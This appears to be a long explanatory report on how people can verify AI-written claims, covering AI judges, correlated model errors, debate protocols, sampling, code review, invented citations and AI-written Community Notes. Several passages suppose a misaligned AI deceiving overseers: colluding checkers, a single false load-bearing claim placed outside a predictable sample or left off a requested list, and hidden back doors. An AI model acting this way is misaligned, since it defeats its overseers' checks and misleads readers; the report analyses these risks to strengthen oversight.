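### How often AI checkers agree with people

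In many systems, an AI compares the claim with the source and declares the claim supported, and no person reads the source. The evidence then no longer anchors the claim, because people are accepting it on an AI's word. A written explanation may not help much, given that people in the CSIRO experiment who saw only an AI's explanation caught about 40 per cent of the wrong answers. Using a third AI to check the second one's verdicts leads back to the regress described at the beginning.

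AI verdicts can still be useful for sorting claims or for decisions where a mistake would do little harm, especially if somebody has compared them with human judgements. The results of these comparisons vary widely. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) tested an AI judge on five ways of classifying citations and found that its agreement with the majority of three people ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 on the kappa scale. In *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal research, agreement between the AI judge and an expert was about 0.82.

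*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found a larger gap between researchers and an AI judge. They agreed only 69 per cent of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim, and 75 per cent on whether an individual citation supported it. In 85 per cent of the disagreements about full support, the AI rated the claim as fully supported and the researchers didn't, so by the researchers' standard the AI was too lenient on about 26 of every 100 claims. Leaving out the system that produced many of the hard-to-interpret claims raised the two agreement rates to 75 and 81 per cent.

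AI judges can be too strict as well as too lenient. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several models agreed with one human annotator on 80.4 to 90.2 per cent of claims. GPT-5.2 was stricter than the annotator, rejecting 12 claims the annotator considered supported, while Grok 4.1 Fast tended to be lenient. Two people who labelled 49 of the claims agreed on 87.8 per cent of them, so part of the disagreement comes from the difficulty of defining "supported".

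When most claims are right, a high agreement rate can hide how many wrong ones a checker approves, as overall accuracy did in the CSIRO experiment. Kappa corrects for this, but officials would learn more from counts of the unsupported claims the AI approved and the supported ones it rejected.

It also matters whether people see the AI's verdict before giving their own. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) used both arrangements. In one, people judged each sentence and its cited passage from scratch, and in the other they also saw GPT-4o's label. Only the first gives an independent measure of the AI's errors, because people who see a label may go along with it.

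### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Onweller and colleagues, whose audit relied on an AI judge, suggest that using several judges could reduce the effect of any one model's biases. This works best if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose 120 of the report's 400 claims are wrong and two AI judges each miss 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Each misses 12, so the number missed by both could be anywhere from zero to 12, depending on how much their errors overlap.

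| Overlap between the checkers' errors | Wrong claims that both miss (%) | Number out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 1 | about 1 |
| When one misses an error, the other misses it 64% of the time | 6.4 | about 8 |
| Errors coincide completely | 10 | 12 |

The 64 per cent comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right between 91 and 93 per cent of the time. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 64 per cent of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than using one model.

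Using three models from different companies didn't seem to make their errors more independent. On the same pairs, errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies as between Google's Gemini models. The models were choosing the better answer in each pair, so their errors could overlap more or less when checking citations.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to citation support, in which nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel, using the formula

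effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth no more than 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. But the correct answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, and many of the items were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings. On items where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine models were still worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

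Other tests have found shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, 21 AI judges were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using different families helped somewhat. The panel also did better than any single judge. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 agreed on wrong statements more often than chance would predict. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people.

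Better models may not solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared errors more often, even after the researchers controlled for which company made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. Agreement between the strongest models, which people are likely to defer to most, may be the least informative.

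Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark another's. Models less accurate than the first scored too high, because any wrong answer the two shared was counted as correct. The effect was often larger when both models came from the same company.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) gives some evidence in favour of panels. Four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 science problems and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one of the six, all four gave an energy per mole when the expected answer was per gram. Agreement is more convincing on problems like these, which have many possible wrong answers, because models that make different errors will usually disagree. When checkers can answer only "supported" or "unsupported", any two who are wrong about the same claim will agree.

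Weaker models can add some independence. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of small, openly available models correlated at only 0.07 with those of the leading models. A panel of six leading and five small models provided about twice as much independent information as the six alone, but its majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, less often than the majority vote of the best three models. Officials might do better to read the claims on which the models disagree than to count the votes.

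They would also need to check some of the claims that the models agree on. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted answers to find out how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for panels that assess claims without seeing sources. If the judges seem likely to miss the same false claims, the system sends their riskier approvals to be checked against evidence.

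All these correlations are between models' accidental mistakes. Misaligned checkers could deliberately approve one another's false claims, and their errors would then coincide no matter how different the models were.

### Debate

In another approach, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or a weaker AI judges the debate. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone could still pick the right side.

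Debate can also reduce the amount a judge has to read. Suppose an AI makes an argument with 1,000 steps. The AI divides the argument into ten parts, and an opposing AI picks the part it considers wrong. They do the same with that part's 100 steps and then with the remaining ten, until one step is left for the judge to check. The judge relies on the opponent to choose that step, but doesn't need to trust either AI to be honest. This works only if the opponent can find the bad step and has a reason to reveal it.

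In several experiments, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters. Judges chose the right answer to questions about the story 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters and a program that marked which quotations appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate, and weaker AI judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. The program followed a fixed rule, so judges could rely on its marks, and the experiment therefore tested debate and quotation checking together.

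The benefits of debate are less clear when the judge already has all the information but finds the reasoning difficult. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that debate did better than a single AI adviser on every task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge hadn't seen, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics and logic. These results suggest that debate would help the public body more in establishing what the records contain than in deciding whether the facts amount to concealment.

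### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate can fail even if one side is honest and highly capable. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which an argument contains a false step that neither side can locate.

Its example is a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Both AI systems can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but neither has a practical way to find its factors. The dishonest system claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor.

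Exactly one of the claims is false. The honest side knows this but can't tell which one, so it has a one-in-1,000 chance of challenging the right range. The dishonest side doesn't know where the false claim is either. The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest AI could make the same argument about a number that really was prime. Here the judge could run the fast test instead, but many real questions have no such test.

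In prover-estimator debate, one AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the false step and instead estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover then tries to show that particular estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

In the example, the estimator could give every range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing no factor. The remaining 0.1 per cent chances add up to one expected false claim among the 1,000, which is consistent with the number not being prime. The prover can't prove any of these estimates wrong without some information about where the factor is. It has none, so it gains nothing from making an argument whose flaw is hidden from both itself and its opponent.

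The theorem behind this method requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities must not overturn the conclusion. A true conclusion that depends on 1,000 separate steps may fail this condition, because a doubt of 0.1 per cent about each is enough to undermine it. The honest side must then find a more stable argument, and there may not be one. The method also doesn't help if the two systems cooperate or make the same mistake, because the estimator will then rate a false claim as probably true.

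### What automatic annotation would cost

In December 2025, Forethought estimated the cost of several tools that would attach AI-written notes to what people read. It assumed that covering a tweet, including deciding whether it needed a note, would take about 1,000 tokens and cost between 1 and 10 cents with a high-quality model. That is expensive for one reader but trivial when thousands of people read the same post.

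A tool that flagged misleading rhetoric and misused citations would cost more. Forethought assumes that someone reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences per page, and that the tool makes five model calls per sentence at 1,000 tokens each. An hour of reading would then use 3 million tokens and cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, though Forethought says five calls per sentence is probably excessive. It also estimates that assessing one person's track record could cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many past statements the AI examines and how thoroughly.

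At the same rate, annotating the public body's 400 claims would take 2 million tokens and could cost less than a dollar. Annotating all 10,000 pages of records would take a billion tokens and cost at least about $330, or about $33,000 if annotating each hour's worth of reading cost $100. Even the higher figure might be reasonable for an official investigation, since a person would need about 333 hours to read the records once.

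These estimates leave out the time people spend reading what the AI finds. In the CSIRO experiment, people shown three relevant passages took 33 seconds per answer. If officials could work at that speed, they could check 400 claims in a little under four hours instead of 80.

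## How much can people check, and who does it for everyone else?

Most readers of the public body's report will never check any of its 400 claims, and the officials may have time to check only some. At 12 minutes per claim, they can check 60 in 12 hours. What they can infer about the other 340 depends on how they choose the 60 and why the report might contain errors.

### What a spot check can find

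Suppose that 20 of the 400 claims are false and the officials pick 60 claims at random. Each false claim has a 15 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the sample has only about a 4 per cent chance of missing all 20. The officials therefore have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one claim in the report is false, their chance of finding it is 15 per cent. As an approximation,

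chance of finding an error ≈ 1 − (1 − share checked × catch rate)^(number of false claims)

The figures above assume that people recognise every false claim they examine. In the CSIRO experiment, people who had passages achieved a catch rate of 81 per cent, which would lower the figures to about 93 and 12 per cent.

A random sample also indicates how careful the writer was. If three of the 60 claims are false, the report probably contains around 20 false claims. If none are, the officials can be about 95 per cent confident that the report contains no more than 18. Sampling works well against carelessness because a careless writer makes many mistakes, and any of them can reveal the problem. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) apply the same principle in proposing that auditors sample an AI company's research to detect widespread failures at modest cost (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate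 Risks from Automated AI Research*).

A writer who wants to deceive may need only one false claim and has every reason to get the others right. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding that claim by random sampling, the officials would have to check 380 of the 400 claims, which would take 76 hours. They would also need to draw the sample after the AI has finished the report, by a method it can't predict, or it could place the false claim outside the sample.

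Random sampling gives a wrong date the same chance of being checked as a load-bearing claim, which would overturn the verdict if it were false. The officials can do better by working backwards from the verdict to find the load-bearing claims and checking them all. The table assumes that there are 25 load-bearing claims and that the officials recognise every false claim they check.

| Claims checked | Hours | Chance of finding any of 20 errors among the minor claims (%) | Chance of finding one false load-bearing claim (%) |
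|---|---|---|---|
| 60 at random | 12 | 96 | 15 |
| All 25 load-bearing claims and 35 others at random | 12 | 87 | 100 |
| 380 at random | 76 | almost 100 | 95 |

The officials themselves have to identify the claims the verdict depends on, because a misaligned AI asked to list them could leave out the false one. Some verdicts rest on a pattern rather than any single claim. A finding that the model hid errors on 50 occasions, for example, could still stand if one or two of those claims were false, but not if 30 were. Random sampling works well for those 50 claims, because a liar would have to falsify many of them to create the pattern.

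### One check for many readers

Checking the whole report takes one person 80 hours, so 10,000 readers would spend 800,000 hours if each checked it themselves. If one person checked it and published the results, the work would come to less than 30 seconds per reader. The others would only partly have to trust that person if the results listed the page and passage behind each judgement, because they could look up any they doubted. Readers would need that record because, as Forethought warns, sources with poor reliability ratings have a reason to attack the ratings and perhaps to create rival tools.

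Because everyone benefits from a published check, each reader has a reason to leave the work to somebody else. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 as the "volunteer's dilemma". Suppose a check is worth b to each of N readers and costs c to whoever does it. If the readers are identical and can't coordinate, each will check with some probability, and in equilibrium the chance that nobody does is

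(c / b)^(N / (N − 1))

A larger audience doesn't make a check more likely. If the effort of checking is half of what a check is worth to each reader, the chance that nobody checks is 25 per cent with two readers, 46 per cent with ten and almost 50 per cent with 1,000.

In practice, some readers have much more to gain from checking than others. A rival company, an opposition politician or a lawyer on the other side may look for errors even if everyone else is waiting for someone else to do it. But critics have reason to look for only some errors. The developer's lawyers would closely examine a report that wrongly condemned their client, but they would have no reason to challenge one that wrongly cleared it.

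Penalties can discourage people from publishing false claims that few readers would check. If a false claim has a 15 per cent chance of discovery, the penalty must be more than about 6.7 times the expected gain to deter a calculating writer. A fine may deter a company or a lawyer, but it might not deter an AI system with aims of its own. Accountability can also make checkers more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more to verify them and deferred less to automation.

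These incentives are weak where checkers are unpaid and anyone can send them work. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026, after receiving many AI-written reports of faults that didn't exist. A sender can produce such a report in a minute, but somebody who knows the code well has to read it before dismissing it. Maintainers could shift some of this work to senders by accepting only reports that include a short program to trigger the fault. This would give maintainers an anchor to test, but they would lose some genuine reports from people who couldn't write such a program.

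The software researcher Martin Monperrus thinks no arrangement of this kind can last. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker." He predicts that reviewers will burn out, cut corners and eventually approve work without reading it, so he concludes that AI should review what AI writes. He offers no data, and his solution is circular for people who don't trust the AI, because they would have to rely on AI to check it. But records from a software company make part of his prediction plausible.

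### Code review after output doubled

Programmers normally submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague can comment on, reject or approve before the change takes effect. Companies keep records of these reviews, so researchers can measure what happens when AI increases the amount of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year.

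They reached the target in the tenth month. The average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90 per cent to AI. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Pull requests that received | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89 | 68 |
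| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39 | about 21 |
| An automated review by AI | about 19 | about 84 |

If these shares cover the same period as the growth in volume, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many as before without commenting.

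The usual signs of quality hardly changed. Developers merged 91 per cent of pull requests into the shared code before the change and 85 per cent after it, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier code changes fell slightly. These figures might suggest that the missing reviews had caught few problems.

The merge rate can't support that conclusion, because lenient reviewers also merge most of what they receive. Reversals are better evidence, since developers who let more faulty code through should later have to undo more of it. But they undo only the faulty code they notice, and a large increase in new code can lower the share that gets reversed even as the number of reversals rises. He and colleagues also estimate that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes corrected old faults or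 new ones from AI.

The researchers looked for problems in the one or two weeks after each AI-written change. The developer who had submitted the change was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they don't rule out slower damage. Automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or undiscovered faults may have accumulated. The company was also unusually keen on AI and gave its developers unlimited use of the tools, so other companies might have a different experience.

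The data are even less informative about sabotage. Software with a hidden back door can work normally until somebody uses it, so developers would have no reason to reverse the change that introduced it. Users complain when software breaks, but a false sentence in the public body's report would cause no such failure. A low rate of corrections would therefore be weaker evidence that the report was sound than a low rate of reversals is for software.

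Findings from public software projects are more mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from all five AI agents it examined merged faster on average than people's changes, perhaps partly because some agents received easier tasks. Yet changes from four of the five drew more comments. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bot-written changes that had gone through GitHub's AI reviewer were 21.5 per cent less likely to merge at any given time. So reviewers on these projects weren't automatically approving machine-written changes.

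Bodkin and colleagues worry most about AI companies, where programmers may review the code of future AI systems in the same way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, and one OpenAI researcher said, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also found that people wrote fewer review comments per line in leading open-source AI projects as the amount of code grew.

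Their remedy is for an independent auditor to choose a piece of research and question the staff responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could, and after repeated failures the team would lose its permission to release anything. This is still a proposal. It could expose a team that had stopped reading its own code, but a team that understood its work well could still miss one carefully hidden flaw.

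### References that nobody looked up

Invented references are among the easiest errors to catch, but expert reviewers still miss them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented citations that the AI-detection company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. They came from 53 papers, about 1 per cent of those accepted, and three to five experts had reviewed each paper. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but its staff confirmed each one by hand. Because the company scanned only accepted papers, the figures don't show how often invented citations led reviewers to reject a paper.

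*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading language technology conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. Half were from the most recent conference. In biomedicine, a *Lancet* study described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) found 4,046 invented citations in 2,810 papers. Such citations appeared in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

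Errors this rare are hard to find by sampling. At the early 2026 rate, an editor who looked up every reference in 60 papers would have about a 20 per cent chance of finding an affected paper. Software can look up every reference in every paper, but people then have to check the references it flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and confirmed that 30 were invented. At the one conference where it could compare years, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

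These counts are a poor measure of subtler errors. A reviewer who doesn't look up a reference also won't notice when a real source doesn't support the sentence citing it, which was the more common problem in the audits of AI citations. Reviewers are usually unpaid and rarely face consequences for missing either kind of error.

Invented references have reached government reports too. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to an Australian government department. The report cited works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. After the department published it, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw that it credited a colleague with a book she hadn't written. He did the checking for everyone else, but few readers would have known enough to notice.

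### Courts and their penalties

Courts have several advantages over journals. The opposing side has a reason to look for errors, the judge can look up any case a lawyer cites, and the court can punish anyone who invents one. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI, along with some where the use of AI was only alleged. The database had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported judges' complaints that the problem was distracting them from the merits of cases. By late November 2026, the database had 2,334.

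New cases may now be getting rarer. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin counted 462 new cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools and doesn't consider the total very large.

The decline may partly reflect delays in adding decisions to the database. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 1,390 of its 2,334 cases are from 2026, including 117 from the unfinished fourth quarter. The other 944 are from earlier years, about 230 more than the database contained at the end of 2025. If Charlotin finds a similar share of 2026 cases late, the third-quarter count could rise to match the first.

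The database also includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 such errors. Invented citations made up 53 per cent, misleading descriptions of real cases 26 per cent and false quotations 20 per cent. Courts probably miss more of the misleading descriptions, since somebody has to read the case to discover them.

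Many of the people responsible don't have lawyers. In LawDistrict's analysis, people representing themselves accounted for 60 per cent of US cases. Barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) gives a provisional figure of 64 per cent for its 100 British entries, compared with 18 per cent for lawyers and law firms. The entries include suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that they don't show which group makes errors more often.

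Penalties vary widely. In Charlotin's entries for April and early May 2026, many people without lawyers received only a warning, while several lawyers had to pay between $1,000 and $2,500. Alabama's supreme court ordered one lawyer to pay $17,200 in costs, restricted further filings and referred the lawyer to the bar. Georgia's supreme court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. Legal Reader puts the total of recorded fines and similar payments in the US at more than $1.15 million. That would average roughly $1,000 across the 1,100 US cases it reports from January 2025 to June 2026, though the total may cover a different set of cases. Such a sum may matter less to a law firm than the public embarrassment.

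Judges and their clerks, who are supposed to catch these errors, have also made them. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law clerk to a federal judge in Mississippi used AI to help draft a court order. The order cited an appeal decision that didn't exist, misquoted the legislation at issue and attributed statements to fictitious people. In October 2026, an appeals court gave the case to a different judge. A judge in Oklahoma has admitted issuing an order containing two invented cases after using ChatGPT for research.

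Some courts have responded with new rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions one US state that now requires filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The person who files the document must therefore check the citations before anyone else spends time on it. The opponent and the judge can then check them again during the case. A lawyer who signs a false verification also cannot as easily blame the software.

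The fall in reported cases isn't evidence that such rules work, since better AI tools could explain it and the count may be incomplete. To test a rule, researchers could check every citation in a sample of filings from before and after it took effect, including citations that nobody had challenged. A citation rule also wouldn't stop a lawyer from citing real cases and leaving out the one that decides the matter, though the opponent would have a good reason to mention it.

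### Wikipedia's verifiability rule

Wikipedia also puts the burden of proof on the writer, though it has no judges or fines. Under its verifiability policy, an editor who wants to include a quotation, or a statement that people have challenged or are likely to challenge, must cite a reliable published source that directly supports it. Other volunteers can remove an unsourced statement without showing that it is false, which takes much less time than refuting it.

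Any reader can check a Wikipedia article, and there is no deadline. Volunteers and automated programs often remove obvious vandalism within minutes, but a doubtful statement can carry a "citation needed" label for years. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found in 2020 that about one page view in 300 on the English Wikipedia led to a click on a reference. At that rate, an article with 30,000 views a month would get about 100 clicks a month, but one with 30 views a month would get about one click every ten months. A popular article's references can therefore get plenty of attention even if very few readers check them, while a false citation in an obscure article may last for years.

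AI makes it easier to add text with convincing references, and volunteers have to examine each reference. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete some AI-written articles without the usual discussion, for example when an article cites a work that doesn't exist. The rule saves volunteers from debating articles that their writers evidently didn't check, but it doesn't help when a cited source is real but doesn't support the text.

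An article can also meet Wikipedia's standard while repeating a reliable newspaper's mistake, and editors who know it's wrong can't correct it without a published source. The standard lets people who disagree about the facts settle what the source says by looking it up.

### Community Notes written by AI

Community Notes adds corrections and context to misleading posts on the social network X. Volunteers propose short notes with sources and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI systems write notes as well, while leaving all the rating to people. X began doing this in September 2025.

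X doesn't show a note just because most raters like it. Its algorithm looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree, using a model that can be written as

predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

where μ is the average rating. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. If people on only one side like a note, the last term accounts for their ratings and the note's helpfulness score stays low. If people on both sides like it, that term can't explain the agreement and the score rises. X shows the note publicly once its score passes a threshold, which in practice requires at least ten ratings.

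Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) run the largest AI writer as members of X's Community Notes team, and report on it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. In June 2026, this AI writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of those that X showed publicly, while using 22 per cent of the volunteers' ratings. The number of notes shown per day rose by 86 per cent between the introduction of AI writers and September 2026. Among posts that received a public note, 42 per cent had only AI-written notes and 30 per cent had only human-written ones, so AI added coverage but human writers were still needed.

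The volunteers' time is still scarce. Of the notes without a final status, 54 per cent had fewer than ten ratings. X therefore requires AI writers to qualify for access to the raters. Before a new AI writer can publish anything, at least 95 per cent of its latest 50 notes must contain working links, and the notes must pass automated tests for abuse and opinion. After that, its daily limit depends on the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A difference of 10 percentage points allows 50 notes a day, and 20 points allows 500. Curl's volunteers had no comparable way to penalise senders who wasted their time.

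Notes can appear quickly, but not always before a false post has spread. AI writers choose from several lists of posts that users have questioned. The median post was about three hours old when it reached the largest list and about ten hours old when it reached the smallest, which requires the most requests from users. When the company's AI and another writer both proposed notes for a post, the AI's came first 60 per cent of the time, though volunteers still had to rate it.

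In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) report a test from outside the company. They built their own AI writer, submitted 1,614 notes over three months and compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all gave the AI's notes better ratings on average, and their feedback suggested they found the language more neutral and the sources better. But only 13 per cent of the AI's notes were shown publicly, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones.

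Timing probably explains part of that gap. AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. The AI's notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

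Both studies measure whether people found the notes helpful, not whether the notes were accurate. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 per cent of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study was published before X allowed AI writers. A rating also doesn't show that the rater opened the source. People who normally disagree can share a mistaken belief, and a note that fits it could win approval from both sides.

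The company trains its AI writer on what people have found helpful, which may teach it to research posts more carefully or just to write notes that sound convincing. Raters can also influence the text more directly. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature that X introduced in February 2026, in which AI drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions. Volunteers can use this to correct an error if they have read the source, but otherwise their feedback may only help the AI make the error more persuasive.

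## Which conclusions cannot be anchored this way?

A volunteer who doubts a Community Note can open the source it cites, but some conclusions can't be checked against any source. Examples include what AI systems will do in 2050, whether a definition of deception is a good one, and how much one damaging memo should count against a year of clean logs. An AI can still answer such questions fluently, and people can check some of what goes into its answer, but they can't check the answer itself.

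### Forecasts that come due too late

People can eventually check a forecast against what happened, and for near-term questions the wait is short enough to be practical. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions and look up the outcomes several months later. They graded AI forecasters by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and GPT-5 scored 0.149. The agents' verdicts on what had happened were only about 95 per cent accurate, but anyone who doubts a verdict can look up the event.

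Long-range forecasts take decades to score. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) graded forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about nuclear weapons and national borders. The last of the 25-year forecasts could not be scored until 2022, and some forecasts about nuclear war from the same project run until 2097. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes. The samples were small, and the study deliberately covered subjects that change slowly, unlike AI. Older forecasts are even less informative. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that many were too vague to score and few gave probabilities.

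People cannot always decide whose long-range forecasts to trust by comparing records on short-range questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them specialists in particular risks and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on general questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate overall, so their records give outsiders no reason to prefer one group's view of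 the long run.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure forecasters' accuracy on the arrival of human-level AI, so it can only be measured on intermediate questions that resolve sooner. How far to trust forecasters with a good short-range record on long-range questions is still an open problem.

When a disaster is rare, people may learn little from the outcome about which forecaster was more accurate. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century and another gives 1 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, the first gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the second gave it 99 per cent, so the odds shift in the second forecaster's favour by a factor of only 1.1.

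What people can check today is whether forecasts are consistent with one another. An AI that gives an event a 70 per cent chance of happening and a 40 per cent chance of not happening has made a mistake somewhere. Likewise, if the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, independently of other years, the risk over a century is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 63.4 per cent

Tetlock and colleagues note that when people work out the risk over a century from a 1 per cent annual risk, some add the yearly risks and get 100 per cent, while others average them and get 1 per cent. Anyone can catch either error by checking the arithmetic, without waiting a century.

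Researchers already use such tests on AI forecasters. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), training made a model more consistent on most of the tests, but its forecasts for an event and its opposite became 46 per cent more inconsistent on one measure. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that improved both consistency and accuracy. A consistent forecaster can still be inaccurate, because one who gives a catastrophe a 1 per cent chance and its absence 99 per cent is as consistent as one who reverses those numbers.

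### Arguments with no outside test

Some questions will never have an answer that people can look up. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that whether AI systems could take over the work of making AI safe depends partly on how well people can evaluate the results. He distinguishes three sorts of work. The easiest to evaluate is work measured by a number, such as a model's score on a test. In what he calls normal science, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it means, but further experiments can prove them wrong. In conceptual research, people think about an argument, discuss it and come to a view, but they get no later result that shows whether they were right.

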